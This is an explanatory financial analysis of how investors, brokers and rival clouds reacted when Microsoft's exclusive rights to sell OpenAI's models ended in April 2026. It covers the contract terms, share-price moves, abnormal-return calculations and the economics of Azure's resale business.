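# How investors, analysts and rival clouds reacted to the end of Microsoft's OpenAI exclusivity in April 2026

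## Microsoft's exclusive rights and the terms that replaced them

On April 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had amended their contract. Until then, Microsoft's Azure was the only outside cloud where businesses could buy OpenAI's models. The amended agreement lets OpenAI sell through any cloud, including Azure's two main rivals, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. The industry calls these three companies hyperscalers because they are the largest cloud providers. Azure's sales exclusivity had helped lift Microsoft's cloud sales early in the AI boom, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft got some things in return for giving it up, and how good the trade was depends on exactly which rights it held before.

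### How a cloud company earns money from a model

Training a large model takes data centres full of specialised chips, and so does answering users' requests afterwards. A cloud company can rent this computing power to the firm that builds the model.

It can also sell other businesses access to the finished model, usually through an API (application programming interface). The customer's program sends the model a request and gets an answer back, and the customer pays by usage. Each hyperscaler offers models from several makers in a marketplace: Foundry on Azure, Bedrock on AWS and Model Garden on Google Cloud.

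Microsoft can also build the model into software that it sells, as it does with Copilot, the family of assistants in Word, Excel and its programming tools. This requires a licence to the model, which is separate from the right to resell it.

Microsoft once had exclusive rights in all three areas and lost them in stages. It also earns money from OpenAI as a shareholder and through a revenue share, under which OpenAI pays it a fixed percentage of its sales. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to June 2026, puts the company's revenue from commercial arrangements with OpenAI at $24.1 billion. That figure includes the revenue share, but the note reporting it does not separate the share from the rest, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI paid to rent computing.

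Investors follow these businesses through a few figures, including committed spend and backlog. Committed spend is the minimum that a customer has promised to spend with a cloud provider over several years. Backlog is contracted revenue that the provider has not yet recognised, usually because it has not yet delivered the service. Microsoft reports it as commercial remaining performance obligation, or RPO. A single large commitment can increase the backlog sharply, years before the money arrives. On Microsoft's earnings call on October 29, 2025, finance chief Amy Hood said the backlog was $392 billion, excluding $250 billion that OpenAI had promised that week (Microsoft, 2025). One quarter later it was $625 billion, according to the table of investor metrics in Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*.

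Azure's revenue rose 40% in the quarter Hood was describing, or 39% in constant currency, which excludes the effect of exchange-rate changes. Microsoft's capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, was $34.9 billion that quarter, mainly for data centres and chips. A cloud company has to spend this money well before customers pay to use what it builds.

Sell-side analysts, who work for banks and brokers, use these figures to set ratings and price targets for investors. One way to judge whether news moved a share is to calculate its abnormal return, which is the day's price change minus the change expected from the market's movement. If a share falls 1% on a day when it was expected to rise 0.5% with the market, its abnormal return is minus 1.5%.

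### What Microsoft held, and from when

The partnership dates from July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to move its services onto Azure, and OpenAI (2019) already called Microsoft its "exclusive cloud provider", although some later accounts date the exclusivity from 2023. The joint press release from Microsoft (2019) called the company OpenAI's "preferred partner", rather than its exclusive one, for commercialising new technology.

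In September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released that year. OpenAI (2020) described it as a licence for Microsoft's own products and services, and continued to sell access to GPT-3 through its own API. OpenAI could always sell directly to customers, because the exclusivity applied only to other cloud providers.

Microsoft invested in OpenAI again in 2021 and began a third round in January 2023, which Microsoft (2023) described only as "multibillion dollar". Its exclusivity was then at its height. Azure was to run everything OpenAI did, from research to consumer products to the API, and Microsoft sold the models to its own customers through the Azure OpenAI Service.

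Microsoft's exclusive right to provide OpenAI's new computing capacity was the first to end. In January 2025, as OpenAI was launching Stargate, its data-centre project with other partners, Microsoft replaced that right with a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer it the business before going elsewhere (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, mostly for research and training. The other terms stayed in place under a contract running through 2030: Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology in Copilot, an API exclusive to Azure, and revenue sharing that flowed "both ways". Microsoft described the API exclusivity as already in force, though none of its earlier announcements gives a clear starting date.

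### The October 2025 agreement

OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft's support came with a new contract, which OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft announced on October 28. The restructuring left Microsoft with about 27% of the company, worth roughly $135 billion. It had held 32.5%, not counting the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds. Further fundraising has since diluted the stake to about 25%, according to Microsoft's annual report. By comparison, Microsoft had committed $13.0 billion in funding and paid in $11.9 billion of it by June 30, 2026. The $13 billion that press reports say Microsoft has "invested" is the commitment.

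OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's future computing orders.

The sales exclusivity remained, with exceptions. OpenAI could now offer non-API products on any cloud, and could give US national security customers API access on any cloud. API products it developed with other companies still had to stay on Azure.

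Some unusual provisions concerned artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI has publicly defined this as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a human, but the companies' joint statements did not include the contract's definition. Before October, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and a declaration might have ended or changed Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI, which stood to gain from a declaration, would make one early.

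The October contract made an independent expert panel responsible for verifying AGI and extended Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. But the licence's exclusivity, the API exclusivity and the revenue share would still end at AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would lapse at verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

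The rest probably had a backstop date as well. The joint statement gave AGI as the only end point for the exclusivity, but on the next day's call chief executive Satya Nadella told investors that the revenue share, exclusive licence and API exclusivity would run "until AGI or through 2030". If Nadella was right, the exclusivity that Microsoft gave up in April 2026 had at most four years and eight months left.

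Microsoft and OpenAI last stated the old terms on February 27, 2026, the day Amazon announced a large investment in OpenAI. They said that nothing had changed and that Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, the ordinary kind in which the model keeps no memory between requests and the customer's program has to send the context each time. Even stateless calls that arose from OpenAI's work with Amazon would run on Azure. They also said the revenue share had always covered OpenAI's income from partnerships with other clouds. This attracted less notice than it deserved, since it affects what Microsoft can earn from its competitors' sales.

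### The terms of April 27

Microsoft's exclusivity ended two months later, in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft posted nearly identical texts that listed the new terms in five bullet points. The table compares these terms with the position in February.

| | Before (October 2025 terms, reaffirmed in February 2026) | After April 27, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing for OpenAI | No exclusivity and no right of first refusal; extra $250 billion Azure commitment | Microsoft is "primary cloud partner"; the commitment goes unmentioned |
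| Sale of models through clouds | Stateless API on Azure only, apart from US national security customers | Any product on any cloud |
| Order of release | No general rule announced | Azure first, with an exception |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Revenue share | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Revenue share until verified AGI (or through 2030, in Nadella's version) | Same percentage through 2030, whatever the state of the technology, up to a cap |
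| Microsoft's shareholding | About 27% in October 2025 | Unchanged by the amendment |

Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary" partner, but the new terms attach no number to that word. A firmer rule requires OpenAI to release its products on Azure before any other cloud, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the features they need. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, paraphrased this odd wording as unable *or* unwilling, which would free OpenAI whenever Azure lacked a needed feature. The technology commentator Siegler, in *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence*, took the "and" literally and concluded that Microsoft still has a kind of right of first refusal, because it must also decline before OpenAI can launch elsewhere first.

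Read literally, the statement would entitle Microsoft to have a product first even if it could support the product but chose not to, which makes little commercial sense. Foley's version seems closer to what a sensible drafter would have meant, but this is a press statement, and the contract may put it differently. The companies also did not say how long Azure's head start would last. It would preserve a good part of the old exclusivity if it lasted six months, but almost none if it lasted one day.

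**Any cloud.** Foley thought the new deal mostly made official what was already happening, since OpenAI had signed with both AWS and Google Cloud by then. That is right for computing but understates the change for sales. In February, Microsoft was still claiming every stateless API call for Azure, and the stateless API is the product developers build on. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) likewise reported that no other cloud provider could offer the API until the day of the new deal.

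Microsoft's OpenAI licence still runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Microsoft can keep building OpenAI's models into Copilot. SiliconANGLE noted that OpenAI could now sign technology-sharing deals with other companies, and that this was the second time in about six months that Microsoft's access had been narrowed, after the October contract excluded OpenAI's planned consumer hardware.

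Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. Bloomberg Law described the payments as a share of revenue from the OpenAI products that Microsoft resells on its cloud, and said Microsoft was released from them in exchange for giving up exclusivity. Siegler put the rate at 20%. SiliconANGLE, citing CNBC, gave 20% as the rate OpenAI pays Microsoft on its own sales, such as ChatGPT subscriptions. The companies' statements confirm neither number.

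Suppose both are right, and a customer spends $100 on OpenAI's models through Azure. Under the old terms, Microsoft passed $20 to OpenAI. Now it keeps the whole $100, though it still has to pay for the chips and electricity. If another customer spends $100 on ChatGPT, OpenAI still owes Microsoft $20.

**Capped payments from OpenAI.** Those $20 payments continue at the same percentage through 2030, unless their total reaches the cap first. It is unclear from the April statement whether they also apply to sales made through AWS. Siegler described the share as covering services hosted on Azure, which conflicts with the February statement that it had always included partnerships with other clouds. If the April amendment did not change which revenue counts, Microsoft also receives a share of OpenAI's income from a rival's marketplace while the payments last.

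Siegler also credited OpenAI with pulling the end of the payments forward to 2030. That looks doubtful, because Nadella had already indicated in October that they would end by 2030 at the latest. OpenAI's gain in the payment terms was the cap.

**No more AGI trigger.** The new terms removed the trigger with the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Foley read it as the end of the AGI clause, and so did Siegler, who thought OpenAI had given up the clause to get onto AWS. The April text never uses the term AGI, though "technology progress" may allude to it. With the exclusivity gone, an AGI declaration would also have had less to end. The licence now runs to a set date, and the revenue share runs to a date or a sum of money, whichever comes first. This makes Microsoft's rights much simpler to value, because investors now have to estimate OpenAI's sales rather than guess when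 a panel of experts would agree that a machine had matched human beings.

### What the companies did not disclose

The most important undisclosed number is the cap on revenue sharing. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026) cited the $38 billion figure on May 11 from The Information, a technology news site, but Reuters could not immediately verify it. The percentage and the sales it applies to are also undisclosed. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), a research note from the financial data firm, says the terms after 2030 are undisclosed as well.

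The April statement also leaves out terms that the October one covered. In October the companies set out when Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's research methods, and verified AGI was one of the triggers. In April they mentioned only models and products. Nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the research rights still depend on AGI or whether the expert panel still has a role. The companies also didn't mention the $250 billion Azure commitment. It presumably stands, since a cancellation of that size would have been hard to leave out of an announcement to shareholders, but the amendment could have changed its timing without outsiders noticing.

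Microsoft published its annual report three months later. The note on OpenAI refers to the October 2025 agreement and gives the combined $24.1 billion, but still no percentage or cap.

A stock market listing by OpenAI would probably reveal more of the terms, because a company selling shares to the public has to describe the contracts its business depends on. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the company had not settled on timing and had warned that "it may be a while". In September chief executive Sam Altman was still in no hurry, according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). Investors and analysts who valued the amended agreement in the spring therefore worked from five bullet points and whatever details had leaked.

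## What investors expected beforehand and how shares moved on April 27 and 28

Share prices respond to surprises, so if investors had all expected Microsoft to give up its sales exclusivity on exactly the terms it announced on Monday, April 27, the shares should not have moved, however valuable the exclusivity was. The price moves therefore make sense only in light of what investors already knew at the close on Friday, April 24, which was a lot.

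### OpenAI's share of the January backlog

On Microsoft's earnings call of January 28, 2026, Hood said that about 45% of the company's $625 billion backlog came from OpenAI, which works out to roughly $281 billion. The backlog had grown 110% in a year, or 28% excluding OpenAI.

The quarter was otherwise good. Revenue rose 17% to $81.3 billion, and earnings per share rose 24% after adjusting for the OpenAI investment. But the shares fell in after-hours trading, as Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley pointed out in the first question of the call. Weiss thought investors were worried about the return on capital expenditure ($37.5 billion that quarter) because it was growing faster than they had expected and Azure perhaps a little slower.

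Brent Thill of Jefferies asked directly about the 45% and said "everyone's concerned about the exposure". Hood replied that she would have thought about the question quite differently. She talked mostly about the other 55%, which she put at roughly $350 billion and called larger and more diversified than most competitors' backlogs. She described the OpenAI partnership as great and said Microsoft remained its "provider of scale", but she did not say how OpenAI would pay.

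Mark Moerdler of Bernstein noted that Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers over six years, while its backlog had an average duration of only two and a half years. Hood answered that shorter software subscriptions pull the average down, and that the contracts for AI chips with the largest customers cover the chips' entire useful life. Those contracts address the risk that Microsoft buys chips and then finds no customer for them, but they don't reduce the risk that the customer can't pay, and arguably concentrate it.

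Microsoft closed at $430.29 on January 30, two days after the call. According to ConvexTrade's *Microsoft (MSFT) in 2026*, that was its lowest close of the month and 11% below its January 7 peak. It is unclear how much of the drop came from the 45% OpenAI figure, because the spending and Azure growth rate came out within the same hour.

This exposure is separate from the exclusivity. The $281 billion is what OpenAI has promised to pay for computing power, and the April agreement apparently left that commitment unchanged. If anything, selling through AWS should give OpenAI more money to pay its Azure bills, so investors who worried in January about the 45% had some reason to welcome the April news.

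Hood also told investors that demand for Azure exceeded supply. She said Azure would have grown by over 40%, instead of the reported 39%, if she had given it all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters. While a cloud company is short of capacity, it loses less when some customers take their business elsewhere.

### The quarrel over Amazon

Investors also knew that the exclusivity was in trouble. In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI over their $50 billion cloud deal, which might have breached Microsoft's exclusive rights. Soni, Sriram and Nellis (2026) mentioned that report in *OpenAI breaks off Microsoft exclusivity*, their Reuters article on the new terms. They also wrote that OpenAI could now take its models to Amazon's cloud "without any technical workarounds", which suggests that the earlier arrangement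 had been awkward.

Judging by the threat, Microsoft thought its rights were worth a lawsuit. But OpenAI was already testing those rights, and Microsoft had a lot to lose by suing its largest customer, even if it won. By April, a negotiated settlement must have looked likely to many investors, though no price or survey measures how likely they thought it was.

OpenAI's own view had also leaked. Soni and colleagues cite a CNBC report on an internal memo in which OpenAI called the Microsoft partnership foundational but said it had limited OpenAI's reach among business customers. OpenAI also described demand since its launch on Amazon's cloud as staggering, presumably referring to its non-API products, which it could already sell on any cloud.

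Microsoft had also been reducing its reliance on OpenAI. It was developing its own models and adding Anthropic's to Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Nadella said in January that more than 1,500 customers had used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on Foundry.

On April 24, investors did not know when the exclusivity would end or what Microsoft would get in return. Some of the new terms help Microsoft and some hurt it, so even a complete surprise might not have moved the shares much.

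### A 23% fall and a quick rebound

Microsoft's shares fell 23% in the first quarter of 2026, their worst quarter since 2008, while the Nasdaq fell 7%, according to Semafor's *Microsoft down, OpenAI up on stock markets* (2026). Semafor attributed the drop to investors' fears that soaring energy prices would disrupt plans for data centres and that Microsoft's chatbot was losing ground to rivals, and to a wider decline among sellers of subscription software, some of which had fallen by as much as 30%. Only the concern about the chatbot was closely related to OpenAI, and it was about Microsoft's own product, whose access to OpenAI's models was secure.

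The lowest close was $356.77 on March 27. The shares then recovered, mostly in the week to April 17. Stock Alarm's *Historical prices* shows Microsoft closing at $370.87 on April 10 and $422.79 on April 17, a rise of 14%. By April 24 the shares were at $424.62, 19% above the March low but still 12% below the January peak.

During the rebound, over the ten trading days from April 6 to April 17, Microsoft's closing price moved by an average of 1.5% a day, up or down. Those moves were unusually large, but traders had seen them recently, so a move much smaller than 1.5% on April 27 would not have stood out.

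### April 27 by the clock

The announcement came before the New York market opened at 9:30 am Eastern time. At 9:14 am, Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) had Microsoft at $416.19 in premarket trading, down $8.43 or 2.0%. (Adding the $8.43 back gives the April 24 close of $424.62.)

*Microsoft Reaches End of Exclusive Access to OpenAI Technology* (Soni and Sriram, 2026), an early version of the Reuters story, reported the largest drop in Microsoft's shares, "nearly 3%" after the announcement, with Alphabet and Amazon up slightly. The fuller version, by Soni, Sriram and Nellis, replaced those figures. It reported that Microsoft fell 1.3% at first but was trading 0.30% higher by midday, with Alphabet up 2.3% and Amazon down 0.73%.

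Both versions can be right if one describes premarket trading and the other regular trading. Relatively few shares change hands before the official opening, so a few orders can move the price a lot. The figure of nearly 3% is fairly close to Briefing.com's premarket 2.0%, and the 1.3% may be the first move after the opening. Reuters gave no clock time for either figure, so this is a guess, but I doubt anyone could make a better one without the trade records.

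By 12:55 pm the shares had recovered almost all of their loss. MT Newswires' *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Partnership; Wedbush Says Move Net Positive for Tech Giant* (2026) quoted them at $424.15, down 0.11%. That was about $1.70 below the level implied by the Reuters midday figure, a normal fluctuation for a share at this price.

CapEdge's *Microsoft Corporation Share Price* lists about 7.426 billion shares, which were worth $3.15 trillion at $424.62 each. At that valuation, a 3% fall is roughly $95 billion. The slide from the January peak to the March low reduced Microsoft's market value by about $940 billion on the same share count.

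The early sellers, who took $95 billion off Microsoft's market value, seem to have overreacted to the loss of exclusivity. By Nadella's account of the old contract, the exclusivity had at most four years and eight months left. Spread evenly over that time, $95 billion is about $20 billion a year, or more than half of Microsoft's operating profit for the entire December quarter. Discounting and the value of customers who stay beyond 2030 would change this estimate. But Microsoft could still sell OpenAI's models and lost only the assurance that no other cloud could compete for those sales. Buyers reversed nearly all of the fall within hours.

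### The closing prices

The table gives closing prices in dollars, except for the index and where it states a time.

| | April 24 | April 27 | Change | April 28 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | 7,165.08 | 7,173.91 | +0.12% | 7,138.80 | −0.49% |
| Microsoft | 424.62 | 424.15 (12:55 pm) | −0.11% | – | – |
| Alphabet (class C) | 342.32 | 348.52 | +1.81% | 347.50 | −0.29% |
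| Amazon | 263.99 | 261.07 | −1.11% | – | – |
| Oracle | – | about 173 | fell | below about 166 | more than −4% |

The index figures come from Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 4/27/2026* (2026) and KRMG's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/28/2026* (2026). The April 27 closing prices for Alphabet and Amazon come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*, and subtracting that day's changes gives their April 24 prices. Alphabet's April 28 price is calculated the same way from the next day's quote on Google. Microsoft appeared in neither day's closing report from Briefing.com, which quotes only the shares its writers discuss, so the 12:55 pm price is used in place of Microsoft's Monday close.

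Oracle's figures are less precise. The stock was trading at $167.35 at 10:30 am on Tuesday, April 28, down 3.2%, according to Schaeffer's Investment Research's *OpenAI Report Sends Oracle, AI Stocks Spiraling* (2026). That implies a Monday close of about $173. Schaeffer's also reported that Oracle was heading for its fourth straight loss, so it must have fallen on Monday too. Barchart's *Stocks Fall on AI Jitters and Surging Crude Oil Prices* reported that it closed down more than 4% on Tuesday.

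### The claim that Microsoft fell 5%

SmarterX's *OpenAI's Microsoft License Goes Non-Exclusive* (2026) later reported a larger drop in Microsoft's shares, of 5% "on the news". Its list of key figures dates the drop to the day the licence became non-exclusive.

The claim of a 5% fall is almost certainly wrong. A fall of that size from $424.62 would have left the shares at about $403. They were at $424.15 at 12:55 pm, so Microsoft would have had to lose another $154 billion in market value in the remaining three hours. Briefing.com said very large companies and technology shares improved steadily throughout the session, and the S&P 500's technology sector, in which Microsoft has one of the largest weightings, finished up 0.5%. Market reports that evening would also have led with a fall that large.

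Later prices don't support the claim either. Microsoft closed April at $407.78, after its quarterly results had come out, only 4.0% below the April 24 close. SmarterX may have conflated the reaction to the contract news with the reaction to earnings. Its article was not carefully checked, since it also calls Andy Jassy the chief executive of AWS, when he runs all of Amazon.

### Working out an abnormal return

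Amazon makes the best worked example, because both closing prices are available and the result is odd. Its shares went from $263.99 to $261.07:

261.07 ÷ 263.99 − 1 = −1.11%

The S&P 500 rose 0.12% over the same period. The simplest assumption is that Amazon would otherwise have moved one for one with the index, which gives:

−1.11% − 0.12% = −1.23%

More careful studies multiply the market's movement by the share's beta, a measure of how strongly the share usually responds to the market. This adjustment makes little difference here because the market barely moved. Even with a beta of 2, Amazon's abnormal return would be −1.35%.

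Amazon did worse than the market, even though it had just gained the right to sell OpenAI's models. The same calculation gives +1.69% for Alphabet, which stood to gain the same right. The contract news could have driven both moves only if investors thought selling OpenAI's models was good for Google Cloud and bad for AWS. That seems unlikely, particularly as Jassy announced the same day that the models would reach AWS within weeks.

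Investors may have already priced in Amazon's OpenAI deal in February and March, while Google's opportunity was newer. That could explain why Amazon's shares didn't rise, but not why they fell. More likely, other factors moved both shares. Communication services, Alphabet's sector, led the market with a gain of 0.9%, while consumer discretionary, Amazon's sector, lost 0.8%. Compared with their sectors instead of the whole market, Amazon was only about 0.3% behind and Alphabet about 0.9% ahead. This comparison is imperfect because each company makes up a large part of its sector's index.

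Microsoft's abnormal return can only be estimated by assuming a closing price. If the shares had stayed at their 12:55 pm price until the close, it would have been −0.11% − 0.12% = −0.23%, or about $7 billion of market value. With the Reuters midday figure of +0.30% instead, it would have been +0.18%. The sign depends on which midday price is used, so the abnormal return is effectively zero. Both estimates are also far smaller than the shares' average daily move of 1.5% earlier in the month.

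### Other news on the same day

The small net change in Microsoft's share price has several possible explanations. Investors may have judged the new terms a fair exchange, or they may have expected something like them since March. They may also have disagreed, with those who minded the lost exclusivity selling to those who liked the end of the payments to OpenAI. Microsoft also owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so its share of whatever OpenAI gains by selling elsewhere would offset part of any loss. The closing price alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the quick recovery from the premarket low shows that investors revised their first reaction to the headline within a few hours.

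Investors had other OpenAI news to react to that Monday. Axios (2026) listed three stories before lunch: the revised contract, a possible hardware deal with Qualcomm and Elon Musk's court case. Musk's expanded lawsuit names Microsoft as a defendant, so news from the courtroom could have moved Microsoft's shares in either direction at the same time as the contract news.

Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon were all due to report earnings on Wednesday evening, and companies reporting that week made up about 44% of the S&P 500's value, according to Reuters' *S&P 500, Nasdaq, close slightly higher* (2026). Investors were also waiting for the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decision and for news of the Iran war. Trading was thin, at 15.6 billion shares against a recent average of 18.3 billion. Investors unsure what the new terms were worth had a good reason to wait, since Microsoft's management was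 due to take questions in two days.

The usual remedy for a slow reaction is to measure over a longer period. In this case that makes things worse.

### April 28 and the report on OpenAI's targets

Before the market opened on Tuesday, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users, including a goal of 1 billion weekly users. This raised doubts about whether it could pay for the computing power it would need. By 8:29 am, Nvidia was down 3.2% in premarket trading and other prominent AI shares were also falling, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*.

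The S&P 500 ended the day 0.5% lower, and crude oil rose 3.7% to almost $100 a barrel. The S&P's technology sector lost 1.3% and the PHLX index of chip shares lost 3.6%. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* for the close attributed those losses partly to the Journal's story and partly to investors taking profits after a long rally. The chip index had risen for 18 sessions in a row until Monday.

Microsoft's shares seem to have held up fairly well. Barchart named 17 AI infrastructure companies and OpenAI partners whose shares fell by more than 2%, and Microsoft was not among them. *S&P 500 and Nasdaq Close Lower* (Fedec, 2026) listed Microsoft among the day's fallers without giving a figure. But the article's index changes differ slightly from the final ones, so they probably predate the settled closing prices, and a share that was nearly unchanged could have closed slightly up or down.

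Alphabet rose 1.51% over the two days while the S&P 500 fell 0.37%, so including the second day raises its abnormal return from 1.69% to 1.88%. Alphabet's shares fell on Tuesday, and the abnormal return rose only because the rest of the market fell further, on news about OpenAI's sales and the price of oil that had nothing to do with which clouds could sell OpenAI's models.

Oracle, which rents computing power to OpenAI, had an abnormal return of -3.5% or lower on Tuesday. CoreWeave, another supplier of AI computing, closed more than 5% lower. These moves were much larger than any that Microsoft, Alphabet or Amazon made in regular trading on Monday, and they came in response to the Journal's report about OpenAI's growth rather than a change to its most important contract. Oracle had already been falling for several days, so the report doesn't explain all of its decline. Still, investors that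 week reacted far more strongly to doubts about whether OpenAI could pay its suppliers than to news about where it could sell its products.

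## What analysts thought the new terms were worth to Microsoft

Brokers' first comments on the new terms mostly favoured Microsoft. Wedbush called them a "net positive", Barclays thought both companies had gained, and Evercore ISI was more guarded. They gave reasons rather than dollar values, but two of the changes can be roughly valued. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its Azure sales, which is probably worth less than it sounds. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are now capped, which could cost Microsoft close to $100 billion, but only if OpenAI meets very ambitious revenue goals.

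### The brokers' case for Microsoft

Wedbush analysts, including Dan Ives, wrote in a note quoted by MT Newswires on April 27 that Microsoft had locked in "six-year IP control" over OpenAI's technology and kept a large stake in OpenAI. They also said that the back-and-forth between the companies was over and that Microsoft could now keep all the revenue from its own platform.

Microsoft already had a licence through 2032 under the October 2025 contract and already owned its stake, so neither was a gain. The April terms changed the licence only by making it non-exclusive, which is a loss, and "control" is a strong word for rights that OpenAI can now grant to other companies too. Perhaps Wedbush was comparing the new terms with what Microsoft might have lost in a longer fight, in which case keeping the licence and the stake was worth something.

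Ending the dispute helped Microsoft, but the benefit is hard to value because nobody outside the companies knows how likely a lawsuit was or who would have won.

PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* called the end of Microsoft's payments to OpenAI the most concrete financial change in the agreement. That seems right, though the change isn't necessarily large.

The broker Wedbush also saw the agreement as a step towards independence, pointing to Microsoft's work on Copilot and its use of Anthropic's models in its 365 software, according to MT Newswires' *Microsoft's Amended Agreement With OpenAI a 'Net Positive,' Wedbush Says* (2026). David Berry of the research firm Directions on Microsoft, whom Foley quoted, made a similar point about bargaining power. He argued that Microsoft can pick the best models to offer, while OpenAI has to keep making the best ones if it wants cloud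 providers to carry them.

Barclays analysts liked having a clear framework between Microsoft and OpenAI. They told clients in a note quoted by Reuters that Microsoft no longer has to build all the data centres OpenAI needs, so it can spend the money on Copilot and other cloud customers.

Part of that benefit predates April, because other companies could already build for OpenAI. But until then Microsoft still needed chips for all the stateless API calls sold through a cloud, and AWS can now take some of that traffic.

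In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, Zitron used leaked documents to report that OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on Azure inference (running finished models to answer users' requests) in the first nine months of 2025. That presumably includes ChatGPT as well as the API. This spending was revenue for Azure, so handing some of the work to Amazon helps Microsoft only if it has a more profitable use for the chips. In early 2026 it probably did, since Hood had told investors that demand exceeded supply. If the shortage ends, losing that work could hurt Microsoft.

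Evercore ISI thought OpenAI now had a strong incentive to sell as widely as it could, but that the effect on Azure's economics was still unclear. Wider sales could help Microsoft through its revenue share and its stake in OpenAI, but they could also hurt Azure. The net effect on Microsoft depends on how many customers leave Azure and how much Microsoft earned from them.

### Azure without the exclusivity

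Reporters covering the contract seem to have found no broker that had downgraded Microsoft or cut its price target because of it. Criticism of the deal came mostly from outside the brokerages. Algeria Tech News, a small trade site, wrote that Azure had lost its structural advantage in distributing OpenAI's models and that companies using Azure to access them should renegotiate their contracts.

It recommended doing so before AWS and Google Cloud had added the models, calling this the moment of greatest leverage. Customers probably had more leverage afterward, because a threat to leave is more convincing once the alternative exists. Pressure on Azure's prices should therefore have grown after the models reached other clouds.

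The exclusivity mattered because companies prefer to buy where they already have a contract. Barchart's *Microsoft and OpenAI Just Ended Their Exclusive Deal* (2026) gives an example from Microsoft's marketplace. Customers there can buy CrowdStrike's security software, get a single bill, and count the purchase towards the amount they have already committed to spend on Azure. A company with a large commitment to AWS has the same reason to buy through AWS, but until April it could not get OpenAI's standard API there. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson said such customers would now be more likely to consider OpenAI alongside Anthropic.

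Still, OpenAI's direct sales had always limited the exclusivity's value. The Information reported in *Microsoft Has Generated More Than $30 Billion in Revenue From OpenAI's Technology, Spending* that over three years businesses bought more access to the models from OpenAI than from Microsoft. The customers Azure could lose in April had chosen it over OpenAI's own API, some for reasons the amended agreement didn't affect, such as already storing their data on Azure.

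### How many sales Azure could afford to lose

Microsoft earned more on each sale it kept because it no longer had to pay OpenAI a share. The gain per sale depends on the old rate, which the companies have not published.

Zitron quotes The Verge, a technology news site, as saying Microsoft paid OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* cites a TechCrunch report that the rate was roughly the same and also applied to Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

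Figures from mid-2024 allow a partial check. The Information reported then that OpenAI's cut of Azure's sales made up 5% of OpenAI's $3.4 billion in annualised revenue, or $170 million. At about the same time, The Information put the annualised revenue of the Azure OpenAI Service at $1 billion. Together these figures imply a cut of 17%, which is close to 20% given that both are rounded and the service was growing quickly.

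If serving the models costs Microsoft $50 for every $100 of sales, the old terms left it a profit of $30 after it paid OpenAI $20. Under the new terms it keeps the full $50. Azure would then need only 30 ÷ 50 = 60% of its old sales to earn the same total profit, so it could lose up to 40% of them without earning less than before.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed 50%. If serving costs are *c* dollars per $100 of sales, Azure can lose a fraction 20 ÷ (100 − *c*) of its sales without being worse off.

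| Serving cost per $100 of sales | Profit under old terms | Profit under new terms | Sales Azure could lose and break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30 | $50 | $70 | 29% |
| $40 | $40 | $60 | 33% |
| $50 | $30 | $50 | 40% |
| $60 | $20 | $40 | 50% |
| $70 | $10 | $30 | 67% |
| $80 | $0 | $20 | 100% |

The trade looks best for Microsoft if reselling OpenAI's models was already a poor business. At a cost of $80, Microsoft made nothing on these sales before April and could lose almost all of them without being worse off. Outsiders can't tell which row is closest to the truth, because Microsoft has not published a profit margin for reselling the models. It also disclosed its revenue from OpenAI for the year to June without giving the margin on that business, as Prior (2026) noted in the Foreign Policy Journal.

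The table also leaves out some things that could change the answer more than the serving cost does.

Azure may have to charge less now that customers can compare it with AWS. In the base case, a 10% price cut reduces the new profit from $50 to $40, and losing 25% of its volume would then erase the rest of the gain. A 20% cut eliminates the gain whatever the serving cost, because Microsoft gives customers the same $20 it used to pay OpenAI. Price competition is therefore probably a bigger threat than customers leaving.

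The calculation assumes that Microsoft stops paying the serving cost when a customer leaves. In effect, it can do so by renting the chips to someone else, which was easy during the shortage of early 2026. If the chips stood idle, Microsoft would still pay that cost and could afford to lose only 20% of sales, whichever serving cost in the table applied.

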